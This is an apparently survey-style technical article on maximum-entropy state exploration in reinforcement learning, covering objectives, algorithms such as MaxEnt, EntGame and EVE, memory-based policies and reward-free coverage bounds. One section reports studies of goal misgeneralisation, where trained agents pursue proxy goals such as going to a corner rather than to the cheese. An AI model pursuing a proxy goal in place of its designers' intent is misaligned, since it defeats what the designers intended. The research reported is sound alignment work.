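# Maximum-entropy state exploration in reinforcement learning: methods, coverage and proxy goals

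## What does it mean to explore without a reward?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Normally a designer supplies a reward, a number after each action that measures how well the agent is doing, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. In maximum-entropy state exploration, the agent gets no reward and instead learns to spread its time as evenly as it can over all the situations it can reach. The hope is that the data it gathers will be useful for tasks that nobody has specified yet. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) asked what an agent could learn without any reward. They proposed, as one natural answer, a way of behaving that makes the agent's visits to these situations "as uniform as possible".

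Most other approaches give the agent an intrinsic reward, which it computes from its own experience, independently of any task. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) sorts these methods by what they reward. Curiosity-driven methods reward the agent for reaching states that it predicts badly. Their known weakness is that the agent can get stuck in front of a source of pure noise, because noise never becomes predictable. Skill-discovery methods reward the agent for learning a range of behaviours that lead to recognisably different states. State-entropy maximisation belongs with the methods that reward covering as much of the environment as possible.

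### States, actions and rewards

A robot on a three-by-three grid of squares starts in the bottom-left square and can move up, down, left or right. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is. The square it stands on is its state. If the floor is slippery, "up" might work nine times in ten and otherwise do nothing, so each pair of state and action has a probability for every possible next state. A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of the states, the actions, these transition probabilities and a reward for each pair of state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

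A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the floor is dry and the robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the top-right square. The best policy takes a shortest path of four moves and then keeps pushing into the corner. If each run, called an episode, has a length, or horizon, of ten steps, counting the starting position as the first, the robot is in the corner from the fifth step to the tenth and collects a total reward of 6.

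In problems with no natural end, the sum of rewards could grow without limit. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward four steps away counts for 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, of its full value. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon because it sets the time scale over which future rewards still matter. For γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is ten steps.

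### Where the agent spends its time

Without a reward, every policy on the nine squares collects a total of zero, but the policies still differ in where they take the robot. They can be compared by their state-visitation distribution, d(s), which is the share of time that a policy spends in each state s.

A smaller example has four cells in a row. The action "forward" moves the agent to the next cell, or from cell 4 back to cell 1. The action "restart" sends the agent to cell 1 from anywhere. A policy that always chooses forward spends a quarter of its time in each cell. Another policy flips a fair coin between the two actions at every step. Only half of its visits to cell 1 lead to cell 2, half of those lead to cell 3, and half of those lead to cell 4, so its visits to the four cells are in the ratio 8:4:2:1.

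To put a single number on how even these shares are, take the Shannon entropy

H(d) = − Σ d(s) ln d(s),

where the sum runs over all states. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Policy | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | State entropy | Entropy of each action choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forward | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.386 nats | 0 |
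| Coin flip | 8/15 | 4/15 | 2/15 | 1/15 | 1.137 nats | 0.693 nats |

The always-forward policy scores ln 4, the maximum for any distribution over four states. Moving a small amount of time from a state with share p to a state with a smaller share q raises the entropy by roughly that amount times ln(p/q). For the coin flipper, shifting one percentage point of its time from cell 1 to cell 4 would add about 0.02 nats. Such shifts can keep raising the entropy until all the shares are equal, as they are under the always-forward policy. The coin flipper's entropy is 1.137 nats, and e raised to the power 1.137 is about 3.1, so its visits are as spread out as if it divided its time evenly among 3.1 cells.

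In most environments, no policy can visit every state equally often. If the only way to a remote room is through the hall, the agent has to cross the hall each time it goes to the room, so the hall will get more than an equal share of visits. The maximum-entropy policy is the one whose visits come closest to an even spread, as measured by entropy.

"Share of time" hides a choice. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, list the versions in use: the long-run share (the one in the table), the average over an episode of fixed length, and a discounted version,

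d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s),

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability of being in state s at time t, the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, … and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The discounted version favours states near the start. With γ = 0.9 the always-forward policy has shares of about 0.29, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21, and with γ = 0.5 it has exactly the 8 : 4 : 2 : 1 of the coin flipper, since discounting by half has the same effect on the shares as restarting half the time. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, argue on these grounds that discounting suits exploration badly. An explorer ought to reach distant states too, and a discount sets an artificial limit on how far ahead a visit still counts. They work with the long-run share.

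d(s) is an average over many possible runs, so it can be evenly spread even if the agent sees little in any one run. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, built a three-state environment in which one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. Every policy that maximises the (discounted) state entropy there goes to a random state that reveals nothing about this fact, and stays there. The visits look well spread when averaged over runs because the state is chosen at random. The example is artificial, but it shows that maximising the spread of visits does not guarantee informative experience.

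### The other "maximum entropy"

The last column of the table belongs to a different idea with nearly the same name. In much of the literature "maximum entropy reinforcement learning" refers to randomness in the choice of action. Its best-known method is soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe as succeeding at the task while acting as randomly as possible. At every step the agent's objective is

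reward + α × (entropy of the action choice in the current state).

The weight α, the temperature, sets how much randomness is worth relative to reward. As α goes to zero, the ordinary objective returns.

Without a reward, only the second term is left, and it ranks the two policies in the table in the wrong order for exploration. The coin flipper scores the maximum of ln 2 = 0.693 nats at every step, while the always-forward policy, which covers the cells perfectly, scores zero because its actions are never random. Flipping coins does little harm to coverage with four cells, but in a row of twenty the coin flipper spends about one step in a million in the last cell, compared with one in twenty for the always-forward policy. This is the standard criticism of exploring by random action. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that a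 random walk can take exponentially long to reach a corner where the reward lies.

Haarnoja's group did observe better exploration and faster learning with their objective. Their agents had rewards to guide them, and some randomness stops an agent from settling too early on one way of acting. But Islam, Ahmed and Precup (2019) point out in *Marginalized State Distribution Entropy Regularization in Policy Optimization* that when rewards are rare, a policy with high action entropy just performs a random walk. Their agents covered complex grid worlds better with a bonus for an approximation of state entropy than with a bonus for action entropy.

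The two entropies can even conflict. *An Intrinsically-Motivated Approach for Learning Highly Exploring and Fast Mixing Policies* (2019) gives the example of a chain of states where requiring actions to be too random lowers the highest state entropy a policy can reach. Likewise, with the four cells, requiring the agent to choose each action at least a quarter of the time lowers the highest possible state entropy from 1.386 to 1.336 nats.

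Recent experiments also measure action randomness and state coverage separately. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) presents a method, ReMAC, and makes claims only about the randomness of its actions. In a side experiment that estimated the entropy of the observations the trained policies visited, ReMAC showed no consistent gain over soft actor-critic. The paper leaves open whether ReMAC improves coverage, and says that answering this would require tests with rare rewards.

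Adamczyk and colleagues maximise a hybrid, the entropy over state-action pairs, which equals the state entropy plus the average action entropy. The coin flipper scores higher on this measure, with 1.830 nats against 1.386. The hybrid can be useful when the goal is to learn what every action does, since the agent then has to try every action in every state. But a high score on it is weaker evidence that the agent has visited every state than a high state entropy is.

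### Explore once, use the data for any task

Designers often arrive at a reward by trial and error, and an agent that starts afresh after each revision wastes a great deal of data. Reward-free exploration aims to collect data only once. The agent explores without a reward, and a planner then computes a good policy for any reward specified later, with no further interaction. Jin and colleagues proved that this is possible when the states are few enough to list and the exploration covers them well enough. In larger problems, researchers take a looser approach, pretraining the agent without a reward and then fine-tuning it, that is, training it briefly with one.

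### The mouse that learned to go to the corner

Where an agent has been in training also affects what it learns to pursue. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes, and in every training maze the cheese is in the same corner. The designer intends the goal to be "go to the cheese", but a mouse that has learned "go to the corner" finds the cheese just as often, so training does not distinguish the two goals. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, which is a different reward that favours nearly the same behaviour in training and clearly different behaviour in some new situations. If the cheese is in the middle of a new maze, this mouse runs skilfully past it to the corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

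In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated mouse on computer-generated mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the mouse went to the upper right corner instead of the cheese.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) stresses that this failure can occur even when the reward is correct throughout, as it was for the mouse, which only ever earned reward for reaching cheese. In specification gaming, by contrast, the agent exploits a flaw in the reward itself. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from incompetence. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When its view was turned upside down, it got stuck and did nothing sensible, which is incompetence. Goal misgeneralisation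 occurred when the agent was given a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. It followed the partner faithfully and accumulated negative reward, a worse outcome than getting stuck.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) traces proxy goals to incomplete coverage of the possible environments during training. Exploration may help when the agent can reach the missing situations itself. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid with monsters, which it could destroy with shields it picked up. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. In 200-step tests, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough for it to see the grid without monsters, did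 not do this.

The mouse is worse off because the layout of its maze, or level, is sampled at the start of each episode, and the mouse cannot move the cheese. A mouse could visit every square of a thousand mazes and never see one with the cheese outside the corner. An agent that maximises state entropy may also have a reason to avoid what the designer cares about. Zisselman and colleagues trained such an agent on mazes in which reaching the goal ends the episode, which also cuts off the agent's intrinsic reward. They show it visiting every other square it could reach and avoiding the goal.

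We can evaluate these methods by how close they come to the coverage that theory requires for every possible reward, and by whether they reach the states where an intended goal and its proxy call for different behaviour.

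## How is a policy with maximum state entropy found?

Entropy is a concave function of the visitation distribution, meaning that the average of two distributions has at least the average of their entropies. A concave function is easy to maximise because it has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck. But an agent can choose only its action probabilities, and entropy is not a concave function of those.

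### Averaging policies and averaging visits

Hazan and colleagues show this with a six-state example. From the start state, the agent moves to a left or right middle state. The left state leads to end state 1 or 2, and the right state leads to end state 2 or 3. The agent then stays in the end state it reaches, so it spends nearly all of a long run in one of the three end states.

| Policy | Start: left, right | Left middle: end 1, end 2 | Right middle: end 2, end 3 | Share of ends 1, 2, 3 |
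|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Second | 1/3, 2/3 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Average of the two | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 3/4 | 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 |

Both policies reach the maximum state entropy of ln 3 = 1.099 nats, but the policy that averages their action probabilities reaches only 1.082. The probability of ending in a given state is a product of action probabilities, so averaging the two policies' action probabilities does not average their state distributions.

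The agent can average the visits instead by flipping a coin once at the start of each run and following the first or the second policy until the run ends. This is a mixture of policies, and its visitation distribution is exactly the average of the two policies' distributions, here 1/3 for each end.

To describe everything that is achievable, let d(s, a) be the share of time the agent spends in state s choosing action a. With discounting, some policy produces these shares if and only if none of them is negative and, for every state s,

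Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) d₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

where d₀ is the distribution of starting states, P gives the transition probabilities, and the last sum runs over all pairs of state and action. The left side is the time spent in s. The right side is the time that comes from starting in s plus the time that comes from arriving there. (For the long-run share, set γ to 1 and require that the shares add up to 1.)

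If the shares satisfy these constraints, the policy that produces them chooses action a in state s with probability d(s, a)/d(s). In the example, this rule turns the coin-flip mixture into a single policy that goes left or right with equal probability. From the left it goes to end 1 with probability 2/3, and from the right it goes to end 3 with probability 2/3, so it reaches each end a third of the time.

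The constraints are linear, so the average of two achievable distributions is also achievable. Maximising entropy over the achievable distributions is a convex optimisation problem with one variable for each pair of state and action. If the environment is small and its transition probabilities are known, a standard solver can solve it. Hazan's group developed their method for environments where the transitions are unknown or there are too many states to list.

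### One new policy at a time

Their method is an application of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a technique from 1956 for maximising a concave function over a convex set. It builds up a mixture of policies, starting from an arbitrary one, and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the visitation distribution d of the current mixture.
2. Give each state s a reward equal to the gradient of the objective at d. For entropy this is −ln d(s) − 1, so rarely visited states earn more. The −1 is the same everywhere and can be dropped.
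3. Find a policy that does well on this reward, using any ordinary reinforcement learning method.
4. Add that policy to the mixture with a small weight η, and multiply the weights of the older policies by 1 − η.

An ordinary reward-maximising planner can do the third step because, near the current d, entropy is approximately linear in the visits, and a linear function of the visits is an average reward. The mixture in the fourth step is always achievable because the agent can pick one of its policies at random when a run begins.

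In a simple example, an agent moves through a house with a hall, a left room, a right room and an attic above the right room. Every episode lasts three steps and starts in the hall. On the second step, the agent is in the left or the right room. On the third, it is still there or has climbed from the right room to the attic. The starting policy takes either option with probability 1/2 at each choice.

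In the first round the rewards −ln d(s) are 1.10 for the hall, 1.10 for the left room, 1.39 for the right room and 2.48 for the attic. Going to the attic earns an average of 1.66 per step, compared with 1.29 for staying in the right room and 1.10 for going left. The planner therefore returns "always go to the attic", which joins the mixture with weight 1/2.

That leaves the left room with a share of only 1/6. In the second round, the rewards are 1.79 for the left room, 1.23 for the right room and 1.57 for the attic. Going left gives 1.56 per step, the attic route 1.30 and staying in the right room 1.19, so "always go left" joins the mixture with weight 1/8.

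| Mixture | Hall | Left room | Right room | Attic | State entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 1.286 |
| After round 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.292 | 0.208 | 1.351 |
| After round 2 | 0.333 | 0.229 | 0.255 | 0.182 | 1.363 |
| Best possible | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 1.369 |

The planner always returns an extreme policy, which improves the mixture only if it is given a small weight. If the weight were 1/2 in the second round as well, the left room would get 5/12 of the time and the entropy would drop to 1.247, lower than at the start.

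The rewards also give an upper limit on how much more entropy can be gained. For any policy, the average of −ln d(s) over the states it visits is at least the entropy of its own state distribution, so no policy can have a higher entropy than the best average reward the planner finds. After the first round, for example, the maximum entropy is at most 1.56.

### The guarantee, and its price in states

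Hazan and colleagues prove that the procedure works for any concave objective whose gradient never exceeds some bound B and changes by at most β times the change in d. To get within ε of the best possible value, it is enough to set η = 0.1ε/β and run

T ≥ (10β/ε) ln(10B/ε)

rounds. The planner has to come within 0.1ε of the best policy for each reward, and the estimate of each state's share has to be within 0.1ε/β of the truth.

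The proof tracks the gap between the mixture and the best policy. Each round multiplies the gap by 1 − η, because the planner's policy earns at least as much of the current reward as the best policy would, up to the planner's error. Each round also adds a small error from the planner, from the estimate and from treating a curved function as linear. If ε₀ is the error of the estimate and ε₁ that of the planner, the gap after T rounds is at most

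B e^(−ηT) + 2βε₀ + ε₁ + ηβ.

The number of states does not appear in this bound. It enters with entropy, whose gradient −ln d(s) grows without limit as d(s) goes to zero, so no finite β or B will do. The remedy is to replace entropy with a smoothed version,

H_σ(d) = − Σ d(s) ln(d(s) + σ),

for a small positive σ. Now a state that the agent has never visited earns a large but finite reward. With S states, smoothing changes the entropy by at most Sσ, so σ has to shrink as S grows. But β is 2/σ, so a smaller σ means smaller steps and more rounds. Choosing σ = ε/(20S) leads to

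T ≥ (400S/ε²) ln(10 ln S/ε).

This worst-case figure is very loose. For four states and ε = 0.01, it is about 116 million rounds, whereas in the house example, two rounds calculated by hand with much larger weights brought the mixture to within 0.007 of the maximum entropy.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to learn them as it goes. The planner in the analysis treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough, and it assigns the highest possible reward to all other states. The resulting policy either does nearly as well as possible on the current reward or soon runs into an unknown state and learns something there. The data stay useful when the reward changes in the next round. With A actions, the total is at most about

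S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)²) + S³/ε⁶

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term pays for learning the transitions. The second pays for estimating the visits from scratch in every round: each estimate takes on the order of S²/ε⁴ episodes, and there are on the order of S/ε² rounds. Doubling the number of states multiplies the second term by 8, and halving ε multiplies it by 64.

### MountainCar, Pendulum and Ant

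Hazan's group also tried the method on three simulated control problems: MountainCar (a weak car in a valley), Pendulum and Ant (a four-legged robot). The states are continuous, so the researchers divided them into cells and counted visits to each. Two numbers describe the state in both MountainCar and Pendulum, and the researchers used a 10 × 9 grid for MountainCar and an 8 × 8 grid for Pendulum.

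The Ant robot's state consists of 29 numbers. To count visits, the state was reduced to the robot's x and y position and five numbers produced by a random projection of the other 27. Each coordinate was then divided into 16 bins and each of the five projected numbers into 15, which makes about 194 million cells. Only the visit counts used these cells, and the planner still received the full state.

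The planners were standard deep reinforcement learning methods, with REINFORCE (a basic policy-gradient method) used for the two small problems and soft actor-critic for Ant. In all three, the researchers report that entropy rose from round to round and that the agent learned to reach the accessible states within a few rounds. The number of distinct x-y positions that Ant visited in a fixed time also grew as policies joined the mixture. This count is more informative than Ant's entropy because each round's estimate used 10 runs of 10,000 steps, so more than 99.9% of the cells would have stayed empty even if every step had landed in a new cell.

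The paper describes its experiments as a proof of concept. Their only baseline was an agent that acts at random, and they did not test whether the data helped with any later task.

The agents were also trained on the cross-entropy objective instead of state entropy. This objective is the average of ln d(s) over all states, and it is highest when d is closest to uniform, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(uniform ‖ d). State entropy weights each logarithm by d(s), so a state with no visits contributes nothing to it. The cross-entropy objective weights every state equally, so a single state with no visits sends it to minus infinity. The reward is therefore −ln d(s) for entropy and proportional to 1/d(s) for cross-entropy. If a state's share of visits falls from 1% to 0.01%, the entropy reward doubles and the cross-entropy reward becomes a hundred times larger.

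In practice, smoothing removed much of this pressure. The conference version of the paper gives the objective as the average of ln(d(s) + σ), with σ = 1/√S. For Pendulum's 64 cells, σ is 1/8, so the reward for a cell the agent has never visited is only 12.5% higher than for a cell with exactly its equal share of 1/64. That version also replaces MountainCar with Humanoid, a simulated body whose state has 376 numbers. A grid was impractical for so many dimensions, so the researchers used a kernel density estimate, which infers how crowded a region is from nearby samples.

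### Faster rates from a guessing game

The costliest part of the bound, S³/ε⁶, comes from re-estimating the visits in every round. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, avoid this by treating the problem as a game between two players. A forecaster announces a distribution d̄ over pairs of state and action, and a sampler chooses a policy, with visits d. The sampler's payoff is its average surprise,

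Σ d(s, a) ln(1/d̄(s, a)).

The forecaster does best by predicting d exactly, which makes the surprise equal to the entropy of d. Against a perfect forecaster, the sampler therefore does best by maximising that entropy, so the value of the game is the maximum entropy.

In their algorithm EntGame, the two players play one episode at a time. The forecaster predicts each pair in proportion to the number of times the sampler has visited it so far, plus one to smooth the forecast. The sampler then plans with ln(1/d̄) as its reward, plus a bonus for actions whose effects are still uncertain, and runs a single episode. At the end, the algorithm returns an equal-weight mixture of all the policies used. One episode per policy is enough because the algorithm needs an accurate estimate only of the running average of the policies' visits, not of any single policy's visits.

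The table compares how many episodes each algorithm needs, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. L is the length of an episode. MaxEnt is the name later papers give to Hazan's algorithm, and Toc-UCRL2 is a 2019 algorithm by Cheung. Tiapkin and colleagues converted the older bounds to their own setting.

| Algorithm | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| MaxEnt | L⁴S²A/ε³ + S³/ε⁶ |
| Toc-UCRL2 | L⁴S²A/ε² + L³S/ε³ |
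| EntGame | L⁴S²A/ε² + LSA/ε |
| RegEntGame | L²SA/ε² + L⁸S⁴A/ε |

RegEntGame, their second algorithm, first explores to build a model of the transitions and then adds a bonus for random actions to the sampler's reward. The leading term of its bound grows with S and no longer with S². (The exponent of L is less certain. The theorem sets the number of rounds of the game in proportion to L³, which does not fit the L² in the total.)

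For small enough ε, this is fewer episodes than reward-free exploration requires, since any method for that problem needs on the order of L³S²A/ε². But in the paper's test environment, which has 31 states and episodes of 20 steps, RegEntGame's second term falls below EntGame's first only when ε is less than about 7 billionths. EntGame has the better bound at any practical accuracy. No matching lower bound was known when the paper appeared, and the paper conjectures that a rate proportional to 1/ε is possible.

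These results assume finitely many states and actions, and episodes that always start in the same state. They also use a different entropy: Tiapkin's group add up the entropy of the agent's state and action at each step of the episode, whereas Hazan's group average the visits over time and then compute the entropy. In the row of four cells, the always-forward policy visits every cell equally often, so its entropy is the highest possible under Hazan's definition. But the step number determines exactly where the agent is, so the entropy at every step is zero and the policy gets the lowest possible score under Tiapkin's.

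The per-step version makes sense when the transitions change from step to step, which the analysis allows. For the usual version, the authors describe a variant of EntGame that pools the counts over all steps, and they conjecture its rate without proving it. They used pooled counts in their experiment, a double chain of states where actions go the wrong way a tenth of the time. Of the policies compared, the exact maximum-entropy policy, which they computed with a convex solver, visited the states most evenly. A policy that maximised the entropy of the whole path was almost the same as acting at random.

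### EVE: an exact answer without running the policy

All these algorithms face a circular problem because the reward depends on which states the policy visits, and the policy depends on the reward. Adamczyk and colleagues solve for the reward, the visits and the policy at once with EVE (EigenVector-based Exploration), which needs no rollouts (trial runs to see where a policy goes).

The method starts from a known result about environments without randomness. If the agent maximises its long-run average reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy, the best policy and how often it visits each state-action pair can be computed from one matrix. This matrix combines the transitions, the reference policy and the rewards, and has a left eigenvector u and a right eigenvector v whose entries are all positive. The best policy chooses actions in proportion to the reference probability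 times u(s, a), and the share of time it spends on each state-action pair is u(s, a) × v(s, a).

For exploration, the reward should be −ln d(s, a), which is −ln(u(s, a) v(s, a)). Substituting this into the eigenvector equations eliminates v and leaves an equation for u alone. In terms of q = ln u, and with a penalty weight of 1, it reads

q(s, a) = ½ ln E[e^q(next)] − ½ ln Σ P(s, a | previous) e^(−q(previous)).

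The expectation E runs over the pairs that can follow (s, a) under the reference policy, and the sum runs over the pairs that can come before it. The first term is large if the pair leads to pairs with high values. The second term raises the value of pairs that are hard to reach, because the sum is small when a pair has few routes into it. Applying the equation repeatedly from any positive u leads to a solution that is unique up to a constant factor.

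That solution still includes the penalty for departing from the reference policy. To remove the penalty, EVE makes the solution the new reference policy and solves again, repeating this until the solution matches the reference policy and the penalty is zero.

Adamczyk's group tested EVE in a grid world where stepping off a cliff sends the agent back to the start. EVE came close to the maximum possible entropy over state-action pairs. MaxEnt and several other rollout-based methods reached lower entropy and needed more iterations. EVE also stores only one policy, while MaxEnt has to store every policy in its mixture.

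EVE relies on strong assumptions, though. The transitions must be deterministic and known, including which state-action pairs lead into each pair, and the agent must be able to get from any pair to any other without being locked into a fixed cycle. The objective is the long-run entropy over states and actions together. A convex solver can also handle a small, known environment, so EVE's advantage is that it needs less computation. The experiment measured only computation, not steps taken in an unfamiliar environment. The paper mentions learning a model when the transitions are unknown, and an extension to random transitions that needs an additional loop.

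### Covering the ground in a single run

An agent that follows one of Hazan's mixtures picks a policy at the start of each run. In the house, it visits the left room in some runs and the attic in others, so its visits are well spread only on average over many runs, as in the three-state example of Viteri and colleagues.

*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) illustrates the problem with an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to go through both. A Markovian policy depends only on the current state, so it cannot take into account whether the agent has already been to the left room. The best such policy chooses each room with equal probability whenever the agent is in the middle. Averaged over many runs, this covers both rooms equally, but in half of the runs the agent goes through the same room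 twice. An agent that remembers where it has been goes to the other room instead.

The usual objective is H(E[d]), the entropy of the average visit distribution, where d is now the distribution of visits in one run. Mutti's group propose E[H(d)], the average entropy of a run, which is never higher than H(E[d]). If the rooms are the same size and we ignore the middle, a run through one room has ln 2 = 0.69 nats less entropy than a run through both. The coin flipper therefore loses 0.35 nats on average under E[H(d)] but nothing under H(E[d]).

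Several agents exploring at the same time are an intermediate case between one run and infinitely many. *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) bounds how quickly the entropy of the observed visits approaches that of the underlying distribution, and presents a policy-gradient method that maximises entropy over the whole group of agents.

Memory does not help maximise the entropy of the average, because the rule d(s, a)/d(s) turns any policy with memory into a memoryless policy with the same average visits. For the entropy of a single run, Mutti and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal. Memoryless policies are strictly worse whenever the best of them has to randomise in a situation the agent actually reaches, because it randomises where a policy with memory would use information about the past.

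A policy that depends on the current time step sometimes doesn't need memory. In the two rooms, going left in the first half of the episode and right in the second works perfectly. This stops working if actions can fail, because the time step no longer determines where the agent has been.

Ordinary planning can find the best policy with memory if each possible history is treated as a separate state and the only reward, given at the end of the episode, is the episode's entropy. But the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. On a grid of nine squares, there are up to 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, sequences of 20 squares. The order of the visits does not affect the final entropy, so a planner could keep only the number of visits to each square and the current position, which leaves at most 28 million combinations. That number still grows exponentially if the grid and the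 episodes grow together. Mutti's group prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The exact optimum could be computed only in tiny environments. In two of them, with three states each and episodes of 9 and 10 steps, the policy with memory did better than the one without. In one of these two, the agent has to swim against a current. Both policies reached the far end equally often, but only the one with memory then evened out its visits to the other states.

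For larger problems, they suggest giving the agent a limited memory, such as the last few states, a fading record of past visits or a recurrent neural network. Jain, Lehnert and colleagues (2023) built such an agent in *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations*. The agent records its visits so far in the episode, and a recurrent network predicts its future visits for each possible next action. The agent adds its record to each prediction and takes the action whose total has the highest entropy. This is the entropy of the expected visits, so it matches the single-run measure exactly only if the agent's future is certain.

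In single episodes on small chains and grids, the agent with memory had 20–50% higher entropy than MaxEnt. On two harder grids, with two and four rooms, MaxEnt visited about 50–60% of the states in an episode, while the agent with memory visited all of them. The comparison favours the agent with memory, since MaxEnt was designed to spread visits over many runs. In the four-room grid, the agent with memory missed a spot and had to return to it later in the episode.

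## Does a maximum-entropy policy cover what every possible reward requires?

A planner can find a good policy for a new reward only if the data show what the agent's actions do in the states that matter for that reward. If the reward could be anything, any state the agent can reach could matter. Jin and colleagues worked out how much data this takes and how it must be spread over the states. A policy with the highest possible state entropy may not collect this data, because it can still almost never visit a state that matters.

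### What the data must contain

Some states are nearly unreachable under any policy, so it makes no sense to require many visits to every state. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant at a given step of the episode if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. If the best policy for reaching a state at that step does so once in a million episodes, the state is δ-significant for δ = 10⁻⁷ but not for δ = 10⁻⁵.

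For significant states, they compare the data with the best that any policy could do. Take a state s, a step h and an action a. The data are good enough if, for every policy,

(probability that the policy is in s at step h and takes a) ÷ (probability of the same event in the data) ≤ 2SAL,

with S states, A actions and episodes of L steps. (The paper uses H for the length, so there the bound is 2SAH.) With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bound is 8,000. If the best policy reaches a state half the time, each action must then turn up there in at least one episode in 16,000.

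That may seem a weak requirement, but it is enough. The planner estimates the transition probabilities by counting and then plans as if the estimates were true. After N episodes, the average squared error of its one-step predictions, weighted by how often the data visit each pair of state and action, is about L²S/N. No policy visits a significant pair more than 2SAL times as often as the data do, so under any policy the average squared error is at most 2SAL times larger. Taking the square root and adding up over L steps gives an error in the policy's value of about

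√(L⁵S²A/N).

About L⁵S²A/ε² episodes therefore bring the error below ε. This holds for all policies and all rewards at once.

Insignificant states can be ignored because rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Even if the planner is completely wrong about what happens after such a state, the resulting error in total reward is at most L. At any one step, a policy is in some insignificant state with probability at most Sδ, so the total error over L steps is at most L²Sδ. Setting δ = ε/(2SL²) limits this error to ε/2. For 100 states, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the threshold δ is 5 in a million.

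The cap on rewards matters when some outcomes are far worse than others. If the designer cares about an accident a million times worse than an ordinary bad step, scaling the rewards to fit between 0 and 1 makes ordinary steps worth a millionth each. ε and δ then have to shrink by the same factor, and states that the agent could safely ignore before become significant.

### How to collect it, and at what cost

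Jin and colleagues collect the data by aiming at one state at a time:

1. For each state s and step h, give the agent a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and nothing otherwise. Run EULER, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, on this reward for a fixed number of practice episodes, and keep all the policies it used.
2. Change these policies so that they choose an action at random once they reach s at step h. Pool the policies for all states and steps.
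3. Run N episodes, each with a policy drawn at random from the pool, and record what happens.
4. Estimate the transitions from the record, and plan for any reward in the resulting model.

The 2 in 2SAL comes from EULER, whose policies reach a significant target, on average, at least half as often as the best policy. The A comes from choosing the action at random, and the SL comes from drawing a policy from the pool, which has a 1 in SL chance of aiming at any particular target.

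The total number of episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

L⁵S²A/ε² + L⁷S⁴A/ε.

The first term is the recorded data and the second is the practice. The paper calls the second term lower-order, which is true for small enough ε, but with 100 states and 10 steps, practice takes up most of the episodes unless ε is below about one in a million.

They also prove that every method with this guarantee needs on the order of L²S²A/ε² episodes, so the dependence on S, A and ε cannot be improved. For a single reward known in advance, L²SA/ε² is enough, so preparing for every reward adds a factor of S.

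The proof uses a state from which each action leads to one of many end states with nearly equal probabilities. If the reward is known, the agent only has to learn the average reward of each action, but if any end state might turn out to be valuable, it has to learn the probability of reaching each one. In an environment with about S states with this structure, the agent then has to learn S² probabilities per action. Jin and colleagues leave open whether less exploration would be enough if the designer had fixed a short list of rewards in advance without revealing it.

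### Cross-entropy protects rare states and entropy does not

Jin and colleagues also write that an exact maximiser of the objective used by Hazan's group would have similar coverage, and that S⁵ episodes are enough for an approximate one. In the main text, they describe this objective as the entropy of the state distribution. But in the appendix supporting the claim, they analyse the average of ln d(s) over all states, which is the cross-entropy objective.

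The appendix argues by contradiction. Suppose another policy visits some state more than 4S times as often as the policy we have found. If we mix in that other policy with weight 1/(2S), every other state loses at most a fraction 1/(2S) of its visits, which lowers the average logarithm by about 1/(2S). The rarely visited state gets about three times as many visits or more, which raises the average by at least (ln 3)/S. The net gain is about 0.6/S, so if our policy is closer than that to the optimum, no other policy can visit any state more than 4S times as often.

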